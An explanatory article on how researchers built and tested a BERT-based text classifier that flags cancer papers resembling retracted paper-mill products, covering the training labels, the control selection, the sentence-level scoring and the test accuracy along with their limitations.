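# How the QUT cancer paper-mill detector was built and trained

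## Paper mills and the idea of detecting them from text

Paper mills are businesses that produce and sell scientific manuscripts and authorships. The QUT cancer paper-mill detector is a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. It measures how closely the wording of a cancer paper's title and abstract resembles that of papers that journals have retracted as suspected paper-mill products. Four researchers built it: Baptiste Scancar and David Causeur of L'Institut Agro in Rennes, France; Jennifer Byrne of NSW Health Pathology and the University of Sydney; and Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology (QUT). They posted the analysis on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2025, before peer review, according to *Low quality papers are flooding the cancer literature*, Briefly's summary of a Nature news story. The BMJ published the final version, *Machine learning based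 screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), in January of that year. The detector flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. A flag means that a paper's text resembles that of the retracted papers, and is not a finding of fraud.

### What a paper mill sells

Many paper mills pose as editing or translation services. According to *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct* (Bless, Waldis and colleagues, 2025), they actually sell manuscripts, author slots on peer-reviewed papers, and citations to existing papers. The buyers are researchers and students under pressure to publish. The trade came to international attention in 2013 through an investigation by the journalist Mara Hvistendahl (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022, *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*).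 Hvistendahl found manuscripts on sale in China for $1,600 to $26,300.

Paper mills also sell outside China. Scancar and colleagues cite Anna Abalkina's work on a Russian mill that sold publications to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. They also describe how mills send one manuscript to several journals at once and may bribe editors. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and shut 19 journals over two years. An earlier estimate was that mills produced about 3% of papers in biology and medicine. The team suspected that the share was higher in cancer research, because the data are easy to fake and there are too few reviewers to check them.

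A mill charging the prices Hvistendahl found can hardly afford to do the experiments. Byrne and Labbé (2016), in *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments*, estimated that the core laboratory work behind one common kind of cancer paper would take six months to a year and could cost more than the manuscript would sell for. This gives mills a financial reason to invent data and reuse text.

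Byrne and Labbé called the likely production method "theme and variations". The theme is a human gene that few people have studied but that could plausibly matter in cancer. The mill creates the variations by writing about the gene in different cancers, such as breast cancer, liver cancer and glioma, swapping the names in sentences that otherwise stay much the same. Reviewers are also less likely to spot mistakes about an obscure gene. If the mill submits the manuscripts at the same time, plagiarism software has no published original to compare them with.

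### Five papers about one gene

Byrne noticed the pattern because she had cloned one of the genes, TPD52L2, in 1998 (Retraction Watch, 2017). Between 1998 and 2016, only 19 papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, mentioned the gene in their title or abstract. Before 2014, nobody had published a "knockdown" of it, an experiment that reduces a gene's activity to see what changes. Then five knockdown papers appeared in quick succession in four journals. They shared no authors, and each studied a different cancer.

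One of the five papers was titled "Lentivirus-mediated knockdown of tumor protein D52-like 2 inhibits glioma cell proliferation", and another was titled "Lentivirus-mediated TPD52L2 depletion inhibits the proliferation of liver cancer cells in vitro". (TPD52L2 and tumor protein D52-like 2 are the same gene.) Many honest papers have titles that follow the same formula, but the figures in these five also showed the same core experiments in the same order. Four of the five had the same sort of bold lettering in their figures.

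The five papers also contained mistakes that no working laboratory should have made. To knock down a gene, a biologist gives cells a short piece of RNA that matches it. For comparison, other cells get a control piece that should match no human gene. One of the papers gave the same sequence for both, yet reported that knocking down the gene slowed the cancer cells, which the experiment as described could not have shown.

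Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble who had written software for spotting computer-generated papers, helped Byrne look for more. They used a measure called intertextual distance, which is 0 when two texts use the same words at the same frequencies and 1 when they share no words. Across 4,094 papers from one journal in the field, the average distance was 0.65, and only 1% of distances fell below 0.55. Fifteen suspect papers, including the original five, averaged 0.44. Using this measure, searches for the RNA sequences and a lot of manual reading, Byrne and Labbé collected 48 similar papers, all by teams in China. In 30 of them, the control sequence, which should target nothing, seemed to be one that targets TPD52L2.

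Byrne and Labbé did not claim to know how the 48 papers were produced. Plagiarism might explain some of the shared text, but it is a weaker explanation for the similar figures from supposedly unconnected laboratories. According to one retraction notice, the experiments had been outsourced to a biotechnology company. *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* (2019) reports that journals later retracted 14 of the 48 papers.

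The distances came from whole articles of about 3,400 words, so they don't establish that titles and abstracts would be enough for a detector. Other evidence hinted that they might be. PubMed has a function that finds similar papers by comparing titles, abstracts and subject headings. When Byrne and Labbé started it from one of the five papers, 18 of the 88 articles they could download belonged to the suspect group. That is a lot for such a crude search, though most of the articles were outside the group. Coda Story later reported on a suspected mill behind more than 500 papers on gene function and cancer, with similar formulaic titles as well as similar graphs and images.

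### Where labelled examples come from

A classifier needs examples of what it is supposed to find, and for paper mills most of these come from retractions. A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, usually with a short notice giving the reason. The reason may be an honest error, or it may be something suspicious that doesn't establish who did what. In 2024, the *International Journal of Molecular Medicine* retracted Piao and Zhang's *Knockdown of SNHG16 suppresses the proliferation and induces the apoptosis* because some of its data looked strikingly similar to data that other authors had already published. The editor said that Piao and Zhang had not replied to a request for an explanation, but did not mention a paper mill.

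Two journalists, Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus, started the blog Retraction Watch to report the stories behind such notices. It grew into a database, which held 55,520 entries when Bless and colleagues used it. Each entry gives one or more reasons for retraction from a list of 106 that includes "Paper Mill". According to *Predicting retracted research* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2025), the compilers draw on journal databases, institutional reports, social media and direct tips. They miss some "stealth" retractions, where a publisher removes a paper without a proper notice. Retraction Watch staff assign the "Paper Mill" tag based on their reading of what a publisher wrote, and some publishers investigate more thoroughly than others.

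PubPeer is a website where people can comment on published papers, often anonymously. People who investigate manipulated images post much of their work there, and the site has played a part in several high-profile retractions. The comments are only allegations or questions, and the journal decides whether to retract a paper.

To train a classifier, developers collect two sets of texts, here paper-mill papers (the cases) and papers they presume genuine (the controls), and label each one. The program predicts a label for a text, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the developers' label, then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After many rounds, the developers test the program on labelled papers they had set aside. They don't write rules such as "look for this phrase". QUT (2026) quoted Barnett calling the result "a scientific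 spam filter", and email filters learn in much the same way. The drawback is that the program can learn any difference between the two sets that helps it predict the label, including differences unrelated to fraud.

### Earlier ways of catching them

The oldest method that led up to the detector checks the science itself. Byrne and Labbé compared RNA sequences with the genes they were supposed to match, and this check became a semi-automated tool, Seek & Blastn. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (Park, West and colleagues, 2022) applied such checks to a wider set of human gene papers. Others have looked for cell lines whose identity nobody can verify. Errors of this kind are stronger evidence than a resemblance between texts because they can be verified. But checking for them takes the full article and some expertise, the method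 only applies to papers that name such reagents, and honest laboratories make these errors too.

Another method is to look for strange vocabulary. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, collected expressions such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "haze figuring" for cloud computing. They suspected that these came from software that translates or rewrites text, replacing established terms word by word. Authors use such paraphrasing tools to get past plagiarism checks. The Problematic Paper Screener now scans the literature for known tortured phrases, and a person checks each hit, because a legitimate paper can contain them too. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), for example, is about the problem and contains so many of the phrases that the Screener will probably flag it. This method won't detect papers from a mill whose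 template is in ordinary scientific English.

Text classifiers can, in principle, pick up less conspicuous patterns. Bless and colleagues trained several on the abstracts and other sections of retracted papers from many disciplines, with highly cited papers of the same years and fields as controls. The retracted texts were more repetitive, with distinct nouns making up an average of 57% of all nouns, against 68% in the controls. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.93 on paper-mill papers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found. BERT, the language model that the cancer team would later use, scored 0.905. On papers with falsified or fabricated data, no model scored above 0.80. Bless and colleagues suggest that this sort of fraud is in the data and may not show in the text, which fits the idea that classifiers detect mill papers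 by how they are written.

Fletcher and Stevenson got much weaker results from a harder test. They tried to predict retraction for any reason, including honest error, and paired each retracted article with another from the same journal and year. Their best model was right 68% of the time and BERT 61%, where chance would give 50%. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly (for example, Fletcher and Stevenson retrained only the last layers of BERT), but the gap is a reason for caution about high scores in this field. A model can't use differences between journals to separate cases from controls if both come from the same journals, and it may partly be learning to recognize highly cited papers if those are the controls.

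Two other systems were built for biomedical papers. Hussain, Sabel and colleagues, in *Automated Detection of Fake Biomedical Papers*, combined the wording of papers with details of their authors and journals and reached 86% accuracy. They also describe a 2023 BERT model that classified titles and abstracts as likely mill or AI products, so the cancer team was not the first to use BERT this way. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, trained a larger language model that writes an explanation for each verdict. It uses the authors' citation records and the reputation of their institutions and journal as well as the title and abstract, which could put little-known authors at little-known universities at a disadvantage.

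### The gap and the hypothesis

Chen and colleagues had already tested a classifier on cancer papers, so Scancar and colleagues' statement that the performance of such classifiers had "never been tested in cancer research" is a little too strong. Chen's team used four test sets of about 300 papers each, on breast, lung, ovarian and colorectal cancer, and kept those cancers out of the training data. But they counted every retracted paper as fraudulent, whatever the reason for the retraction, and their model used the authors and journal as well as the text. None of the earlier studies that Scancar's team cites had trained a model on paper-mill cases from cancer research and then run it across the whole field.

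The team hypothesized that mills write from templates and that the templates probably extend to titles and abstracts. Earlier reports had found templates mainly in layouts and figure legends, so this extension could have been wrong. It was also convenient, since millions of abstracts are free to download while many full texts are behind paywalls. The team also hypothesized that the templates are specific to a field and to a type of article. A mill's knockdown paper on gastric cancer should then share more wording with its knockdown paper on glioma than with any engineering paper it sells, and the signal should be stronger for a model trained only on cancer papers. For the same reason, the team left out literature reviews and clinical trials. Mills may well sell those too, but the team expected these articles to follow their own templates, which would need separate models.

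## The papers used as examples of paper-mill and genuine work

To train a model on cancer papers alone, Scancar and colleagues needed many known paper-mill papers from that field and about as many presumably genuine ones. They took the paper-mill papers from the Retraction Watch database, which held 64,457 records in June 2025. They excluded papers that PubMed doesn't index and records that weren't retractions, such as corrections and expressions of concern (a journal's warning that a paper may be unreliable). Of the remaining retracted papers, 5,657 had the tag "Paper Mill".

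The restriction to PubMed probably removed many suspected mill papers. In *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*, Cheng, Yang and Allen counted 10,409 papers with the tag up to 2024, according to Price (2026). Common keywords in the papers from 2011 to 2016 were mostly biomedical, including "cells" and "cancer". By 2021 to 2024 they had shifted to computing terms such as "model" and "algorithm", and PubMed covers little computer science.

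The team then looked for the 5,657 papers in their cancer corpus, a set of 2.6 million cancer papers they had picked out of PubMed by keyword, and found 2,270. For 68 of these, the retraction notice had replaced the original text. The team removed those 68, leaving 2,202 cases, because a model trained on such texts might just learn to recognize retraction notices.

### What the "Paper Mill" tag rests on

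Retraction Watch introduced the tag in February 2021 for papers "believed or known" to come from a mill, and gave it a longer definition in February 2025. Staff can use it if a journal, publisher or institution states that a paper came from a mill, if the paper is on a list of mill papers, or if staff themselves find that several criteria for mill papers apply.

Besides reading the publisher's notice, the staff who assign the tag check the blog's own reporting, institutions' findings of misconduct and sometimes press coverage (Retraction Watch, 2023). They may revise the reasons later if they learn more.

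The notices vary a good deal. *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that used the same tag, describes some of the wording behind it. Some publishers name a paper mill outright, while others mention a "third-party editing service" or note that a paper resembles papers by different authors.

The better documented cases include 204 cancer retractions that Byrne and her co-authors collected in March 2022 for *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*. They included a paper only if its retraction notice mentioned a paper mill, an undisclosed third party or the sale of the article. All 204 papers came from China, and 82% had a human gene in the title. Three years later, the detector's developers had more than ten times as many cases.

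Much of that growth probably came from Hindawi. It barely featured among the 204, but its owner, Wiley, is the most frequent publisher among the 2,202, mainly because of Hindawi's journals. According to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023), Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023. That was more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year. Wiley blamed paper mills that had infiltrated special issues, which are collections of papers that guest editors manage instead of a journal's regular editors.

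In Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023), Elisabeth Bik, a specialist in image integrity, checked some of the retracted papers. All of them had the same notice, in which Hindawi reported "one or more" of six problems, including inappropriate citations, incoherent content and manipulated peer review. Hindawi didn't mention paper mills in the notice, and said it hadn't investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation. In another version, Hindawi alerted readers only to compromised peer review.

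Bik thought the retractions were solid. One of the papers, on diagnosing liver cancer with MRI and blood markers, had appeared in a special issue on epigenetics but never mentioned the subject, and its authors didn't say which hospital the patients came from. These are good reasons to distrust a paper, but they don't establish who wrote it. Some authors may have written a poor paper themselves and paid only to get it through peer review easily. The title and abstract would then contain no mill template, and a detector trained only on titles and abstracts would be learning from a wrong label.

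Wrong labels may also come in batches. About three quarters of the 204 notices in Byrne's collection belonged to mass retractions, in which a publisher withdraws many papers together. One mistaken judgement could therefore mislabel dozens of papers from the same journal and perhaps on the same subject. Such errors harm a model more than the same number scattered at random, because the model can learn the pattern. Scancar and colleagues assumed that all their cases were mill products, while acknowledging that nobody knows the ground truth. They didn't estimate how many were mislabelled.

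### Finding papers to stand in for genuine research

The controls were harder to choose, because there is no database of papers known to be genuine, and checking thousands of them properly would take years. A random sample of cancer papers would have included mill papers that nobody had caught. If 3% of cancer papers came from mills, about 66 of 2,202 random controls would too, and at 10% it would be about 220. The model would be trained to treat these papers as genuine, and correctly flagging one in testing would count as a false positive.

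Controls that closely resemble the cases could make this worse. Matching by journal, as Fletcher and Stevenson did, is risky because a journal that has published some mill papers has probably published others. Matching by subject carries a similar risk. González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *The landscape of biomedical research*, mapped abstracts by the similarity of their text. Retracted papers clustered in a few areas, especially research on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes). In one small area, journals had retracted 11.8% of the papers, and the researchers suggested that the unretracted ones nearby may need investigating too.

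Scancar's team instead looked for controls where they expected few mill papers. About a third were randomly selected cancer papers from Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian institutions, because Retraction Watch had recorded no paper-mill retractions from those countries. Another third came from *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*, cell and molecular biology journals that the team relied on for their prestige. The team left out papers in these journals from China, Taiwan and the three Nordic countries.

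With only these two groups, few of the controls would have come from Chinese-speaking authors, while most of the cases did. The model could have done well just by recognizing how Chinese scientists write English. To reduce that risk, the team added 101 papers (5% of the controls) from Chinese institutions, all published in the same four journals. They also used OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, to add 600 of the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan (28%). Most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin, but the cancer corpus contained only one Taiwanese paper with a paper-mill retraction.

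In June 2025, the team looked up every control on PubPeer and removed any with a reported problem. A paper without comments may be sound, or nobody may have looked at it closely. People who search for manipulated images also have little to examine in some papers, such as a Norwegian survey of cancer survivors.

### The image experts' list

The team kept a second set of 3,094 suspected mill papers for testing. These came from online lists by "integrity sleuths", people who investigate published research, many of them under pseudonyms. The lists are gathered in a "Spreadsheet of spreadsheets", which Scancar and colleagues credit to a PubPeer user called Hoya camphorifolia. Sleuths can group papers by similarities in their figures. In a comment quoted by For Better Science (2021), this user wrote that the Western blots (images in which proteins appear as dark bands) and other figures in one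 paper had a layout that many other papers seemed to share, and linked to a spreadsheet of them.

The evidence for these labels is therefore mainly in the images, which the detector doesn't use. That makes the set a useful test, because the experts didn't choose the papers mainly for the wording of their abstracts. But people manipulate images outside paper mills too, and Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' methods and transparency may vary.

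| | Retraction Watch cases | Experts' cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of papers | 2,202 | 3,094 |
| Use | Training, tuning and a first test | A further test |
| Main evidence | Retraction notices and background checks | Signs of image manipulation |
| Most frequent publishers | Wiley (via Hindawi), Spandidos, Informa | Springer Nature, Wiley, Spandidos |
| Years of publication | 2007–2024, with a peak in 2022 | 2010–2024, with a peak in 2019–2020 |

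The two sets differ in publisher and date, so a model that had only learned to recognize Hindawi papers from 2022 should do badly on the experts' cases. But both sets contain many papers from Chinese institutions, and their titles often mention microRNAs, long non-coding RNAs (longer RNA molecules that don't code for proteins) and lung cancer. A model that relied on country or subject could therefore do well on both.

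The judgements behind the experts' set and the Retraction Watch set overlap more than Scancar and colleagues' description of the experts' set as "entirely independent" suggests, although they removed the papers that were in both. Retraction Watch can tag a paper as mill work because it appears on a list of mill papers, and sleuths also helped to bring about the Hindawi retractions. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist who blogs as deevybee (2023), names Hoya camphorifolia among those who commented on Hindawi's special issues on PubPeer, sometimes more than 100 times a day. Any type of mill paper that sleuths tend to overlook is probably missing from both sets. The team expects the model to miss such papers, since it can only learn features in its training set.

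For the 3,094 cases, the team drew 3,100 new controls from Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian institutions and from the same four journals. They mention no Taiwanese papers this time. If they included none, these controls were a weaker check than the training controls on whether the model mistakes Chinese authors' English for a sign of fraud.

### How else the cases and controls differ

The cases and controls differ most obviously in country. The papers held back for testing, from both sources together, were half cases and half controls, and 47% had a first author in China. Few of the controls can have been Chinese under the selection rules, so roughly nine in ten cases must have been. If the proportion was similar in the training data, about 19 out of 20 Chinese papers there were cases. The model's input includes the authors' English but not their addresses.

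They also differ in prestige. More than a third of the training controls came from four elite journals, and over a quarter were among Taiwan's most cited cancer papers. Such papers tend to have more funding, more experienced authors and better editing than most other papers, honest or not. The detector most needs to distinguish a mill's gene study from an honest one by doctors at a Chinese hospital, published in a less prestigious journal. The training controls include no honest papers of this kind, because all the Chinese controls came from the four elite journals.

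The cases and controls probably also differ in subject. The cases are mostly about cancer biology and treatment, with many papers on genes, while a random selection of Nordic cancer research will include more studies of populations and patient care. The controls from the four journals are closer to the cases because these journals publish a lot about genes and cells. But Scancar and colleagues don't describe matching the papers by subject or year, so the model may have learned some of these differences along with any mill templates.

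The team argue that their choice of controls kept out undetected mill papers and made the contrast between the two groups clearer. They describe the controls as "proxies for quality research" and point out that the retraction data support their choice of countries and journals. They are also somewhat reassured that the model's later errors included few false alarms.

The first of these arguments is reasonable, but the team may have avoided a small problem by accepting a larger one. A classifier can often cope with a few percent of wrong labels if they are scattered at random. A consistent difference in country or journal between the paper-mill and genuine papers is a bigger danger, because the model can learn that difference and still score well on test papers chosen in the same way.

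Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the controls is "open to criticism", that people checked only a limited number of the labels, and that the model may still associate Chinese scientific writing with paper mills. They add that the strong contrast between the paper-mill and genuine examples may make the model worse at detecting subtler fabrication. Earlier studies had also found suspected mill papers in high-impact cancer journals, so a journal's prestige does not guarantee that its papers are honest. The team suggest manually verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers in future work. If that set included enough ordinary papers, developers could directly measure how often the detector flags honest Chinese research.

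## How the model turns a title and abstract into a score

The detector uses only a paper's title and abstract. It does not use the main text, figures, data or reference list, or the authors' names, their institutions or the journal. It therefore has no access to most of what made Byrne and Labbé suspicious of the TPD52L2 papers, such as the RNA sequences and the matching figures.

Using only titles and abstracts let Scancar and colleagues avoid paywalls and screen millions of papers with far less computing. They think adding the full text, or selected sections of it, could improve the results.

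Before training, the team removed journal-specific formatting from the abstracts. They don't list in the main paper what this covered, but many journals print headings such as "Objective" or "Materials and methods" within the abstract, each in its own style. A few publishers account for many of the cases, so a model that recognized their headings could score well without learning anything about paper mills. The team also used an "uncased" version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case. This removes another clue to the journal, since some journals capitalize every main word of a title and others only the first. It also removes some biological information, because "KRAS" usually means the human gene and "Kras" the mouse one, and both become "kras".

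### What BERT learns from ordinary text

BERT stands for "bidirectional encoder representations from transformers". Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *BERT* (2018) as a general-purpose model that developers could adapt to many tasks. It is a neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple calculations. The results depend on adjustable values called parameters. BERT base, the version the cancer team used, has 110 million of them.

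BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, using a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common English words have their own tokens, while rarer words, such as the gene name TPD52L2, are split into several. BERT then gives each token a list of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three lists: one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the passage it belongs to. Without the position numbers, the network would process "gene A suppresses gene B" and "gene B suppresses gene A" identically.

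The lists pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention works out how relevant every other token is to a given token, and mixes in some of their numbers accordingly. Each layer does this 12 times in parallel with different parameters, so one calculation might link a verb with its subject while another links an abbreviation with its full form. By the last layer, a token's numbers reflect its context. For example, "expression" can refer to a face or a gene, and in "expression of the gene" the meaning only becomes clear from a later word. BERT can use that word because each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it, whereas in OpenAI's first GPT model a token could draw only on those before it.

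Devlin and colleagues set the parameters mainly by training BERT to fill in missing words, a stage called pretraining. They used English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT predicts them from the rest of the text. In "Knockdown of the gene ___ the growth of tumour cells", for example, a good guess would be "slowed" or "inhibited", and the words on both sides of the gap help to narrow it down. Nobody has to label the text, because the original words are the answers.

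The procedure blanks out only 80% of the chosen tokens, replaces 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. The texts BERT processes later have no blanks, and this mixture makes the change less abrupt.

In a second pretraining task, BERT received two passages and predicted whether the second had followed the first. In half of the pairs it had, and in the other half it came from somewhere else. This task was meant to teach the model how sentences relate to each other. The cancer detector makes little use of this skill because it reads one sentence at a time.

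### From a sentence to a probability

After pretraining, BERT can fill in blanks, but it has no output that means "paper mill". Developers add one by fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of a specific task.

BERT places a special marker at the start of every text. As the marker passes through the layers, it takes in information from the other tokens and becomes a list of 768 numbers that can serve as a summary of the whole text, though a poor one until fine-tuning improves it. For classification, Devlin and colleagues added one layer on top. For each possible label, this layer multiplies the 768 numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results. Two labels require 1,536 new weights, compared with the 110 million parameters already in the model.

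The new layer produces two scores, *a* for "paper mill" and *b* for "genuine". A function called softmax turns them into a probability of "paper mill":

*p* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Here exp(*a*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. If the two scores are equal, *p* is 0.5. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, *p* is 0.88. The probability of "genuine" is 1 − *p*.

The model is trained to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. If *p* is the probability the model gives to "paper mill", the loss is −log(*p*) for a sentence labeled "paper mill" and −log(1 − *p*) for one labeled "genuine". For a paper-mill sentence, the loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss far more than less confident ones. After each small batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce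 the loss. These are the standard formulas for BERT. Scancar and colleagues report adding a new classification layer to the public version of BERT base, but they don't write out their loss in the main paper.

Standard fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, not only the new weights, but it is still quick. Starting from the pretrained model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in an hour or less on one of Google's specialized processors. A few thousand labelled papers can be enough because the model doesn't have to learn English from them.

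### One label for every sentence

BERT can take in at most 512 tokens at once, perhaps 300 to 400 words of scientific English. Most abstracts would fit, but the longest would lose their final sentences, which usually contain the conclusions. To avoid this, the cancer team split each title and abstract into sentences and gave BERT one at a time. During training, every sentence had the label of the paper it came from.

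Each sentence in the training data was labelled according to the paper it came from, without anyone judging the sentence itself. One of the tasks on which Devlin and colleagues tested BERT used extracts from film reviews that people had rated as positive or negative, so the labels described the text the model was reading. BERT base was right 93.5% of the time. By contrast, a paper-mill abstract may open with "Gastric cancer is one of the most common cancers worldwide". That is true, and honest researchers often write it, but it goes into the training data as a paper-mill sentence.

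This may do less damage than expected. If a sentence like that appears 60 times in the cases and 40 times in the controls, the score that minimizes total loss is 0.6, the share of its appearances that are in cases. A sentence equally common in both groups should end up near 0.5, while sentences found mostly in one group move towards 0 or 1.

The argument depends on the controls containing such sentences too. If few controls are about gastric cancer, even a true and ordinary remark about gastric cancer will get a high score. A network with 110 million parameters can also memorize training sentences along with their labels, in which case its confidence about those sentences means very little.

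Splitting the text into sentences does provide more examples. At ten sentences per paper, the 3,082 training papers would yield about 31,000, although sentences from the same paper are hardly independent evidence.

The greater limitation is probably that the model never processes two sentences together. Scancar and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that paper-mill papers often lack coherence between sections, but this model can't detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. It also can't measure repetition across an abstract, though Bless and colleagues found that retracted papers were unusually repetitive. Because the order of the sentences is lost, the model can't detect a fixed sequence of experiments like the one in the five TPD52L2 papers. It can still recognize a template whose stock phrases fit within a single sentence.

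BERT accepts any stretch of text as a "sentence", so the team could have entered each title and abstract together, keeping most abstracts whole and splitting only text that was too long. They don't compare the two approaches using the same model in the main paper.

### From sentence scores to a flag

When the detector screens a paper, BERT gives each sentence a probability, and the paper's score is the average of these probabilities. The example below uses invented sentences and scores for a paper about knocking down a gene.

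| Invented sentence | Invented score |
| --- | --- |
| Title, naming the gene and the cancer | 0.98 |
| The gene's role in this cancer remains unclear | 0.95 |
| The tissue samples came from 60 patients | 0.40 |
| Knockdown of the gene slowed the growth of the cells | 0.91 |
| More of the cells died | 0.88 |
| The gene acted by way of a microRNA | 0.97 |
| Follow-up lasted five years | 0.35 |
| The gene may be a target for treatment | 0.93 |
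| **Average** | **0.80** |

Without the two ordinary sentences, about the patients and the follow-up, the average would be 0.94.

Averaging limits the effect of any one sentence. In a paper with eight sentences, changing one sentence's score can move the average by at most 0.125. A genuine paper with one stock phrase that scores 0.99 and seven other sentences at 0.10 would average only 0.21. But a paper-mill paper would also get a low score if its template covered only a sentence or two. The title counts for no more than any other sentence, however formulaic it is.

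It is safer to read the average as a measure of resemblance than as a probability, the term Scancar and colleagues use. If eight sentences each score 0.70, their average is 0.70. But if they were eight independent pieces of evidence, each favouring a paper mill by 7 to 3, together they would make a paper mill more than 99% likely in a half-and-half mix of cases and controls. Sentences by the same authors on the same subject are not independent, so 99% is too high, but 70% isn't necessarily right. The cancer literature isn't a half-and-half mix either. The team suggest that future work could calibrate the scores by adjusting them until, for example, about 80% of the papers that score 0.80 really are cases.

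The team also tried to use the order of the sentences. They fed the sentence probabilities into a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights each input, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It could learn, for example, to give the title or the last sentence more weight. The logistic regression did no better than the plain average, so they didn't use it.

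That result suggests that a sentence's position adds little to its score. It doesn't show whether the order of the content matters, because the regression received only the probabilities. A sentence describing a knockdown and one describing a survival analysis could both score 0.91, so the regression couldn't learn that one experiment usually follows another.

Finally, the detector compares the average with a threshold and flags the paper if the average is high enough. It would flag the invented paper above at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.90. The team set their threshold to favour specificity, the share of genuine papers that the detector leaves unflagged, over sensitivity, the share of paper-mill papers that it flags. This makes sense for screening 2.6 million papers because, if most of them are genuine, each extra percentage point of false positives would mean wrongly flagging about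 25,000 papers. However, it also means that the detector misses more paper-mill papers.

The main paper doesn't give the threshold or say which papers the team used to choose it. If they used the same papers to test the model, the test results will look slightly too good. The paper also doesn't show how the scores are spread out, so a reader can't tell whether most flagged papers scored far above the threshold or only just reached it. If most only just reached it, a small change to the threshold would greatly change the number of flags.

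### Tuning, and the other models they tried

The team divided the 4,404 labelled papers into 3,082 for training (70%), 771 for tuning (17.5%) and 551 for a first test (12.5%), with almost equal numbers of cases and controls in each set. They kept all the sentences of a paper in the same set. If they had shuffled the sentences, the model could have been trained on half of an abstract and tested on the other half, where a rare gene name might have revealed the label. Splitting by paper doesn't separate different papers from the same mill, so the first test may still have included templates that also appeared in the training set.

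Tuning means choosing the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, and the number of passes through the training data. For a set of standard language tasks, Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates per task, always with three passes and batches of 32 examples. The cancer team ran 150 trials and kept one final model, but they don't report its settings in the main paper.

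The best of the 150 trials probably scored high partly by chance. On 771 papers, a model that is right 90% of the time would typically score about one percentage point above or below that by chance alone. This is why the team needed the other 551 papers, which it had not used for training or tuning.

Training also involves chance, because the new layer starts with random weights and the examples are usually in random order. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best model. BERT base may be more stable, but two models with the same accuracy can still disagree about individual papers. Scancar and colleagues report results for only one model, so it isn't clear how many of the 261,245 flagged papers would be flagged again after retraining from a different random start.

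Early on, the team compared BERT with five related models:

- RoBERTa has much the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on more text.
- BioBERT is BERT with additional pretraining on biomedical papers.
- PubMedBERT learned from PubMed abstracts from the start and has its own biomedical vocabulary, so it breaks fewer technical terms into fragments.
- Longformer can read up to 4,096 tokens at once, because most of its tokens attend only to their neighbours.
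- Clinical Longformer is a version of Longformer with further pretraining on hospital notes.

The two biomedical models could show whether training on biomedical text helps, and the two Longformers could process a whole abstract without splitting it. If Longformer did no better than BERT, processing sentences separately probably loses little, but if it did clearly better, the team gave up some accuracy for speed. The main paper has no scores for any of the five, and Scancar and colleagues don't say there that BERT beat them. They say they chose BERT for its "strong performance" and because it needs relatively little computation.

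The list doesn't include BERT large, which has 340 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues found that it did better than BERT base on every task they tried, especially those with little training data. On a task with only 2,500 training examples, BERT large scored 70.1% and BERT base scored 66.4%. Running BERT large on millions of papers would have taken considerably more computation.

The main paper also doesn't mention a much simpler classifier, such as one that only counts words. If counting words worked nearly as well, the detector would be relying mostly on vocabulary, and BERT's use of context would add little. The team acknowledge that they tried only a limited set of configurations and that a less demanding method might do just as well. They have not released the model or its code, so other researchers can't easily check this on the detector itself. Those researchers could train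 a simple classifier on similar papers, though, because the sources of the labelled papers are public.

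## How well it did on papers it had not seen

Scancar and colleagues tested the final model on two sets of labelled papers that they had not used for training or tuning. The internal test used the papers they had set aside from the Retraction Watch cases and their controls. The external test used the image experts' cases and a new set of controls.

| | Internal test | External test |
| --- | --- | --- |
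| Cases flagged | 239 of 276 | 2,698 of 3,094 |
| Cases missed | 37 | 396 |
| Controls cleared | 263 of 275 | 3,073 of 3,100 |
| Controls wrongly flagged | 12 | 27 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 87% |
| Specificity | 96% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 93% |

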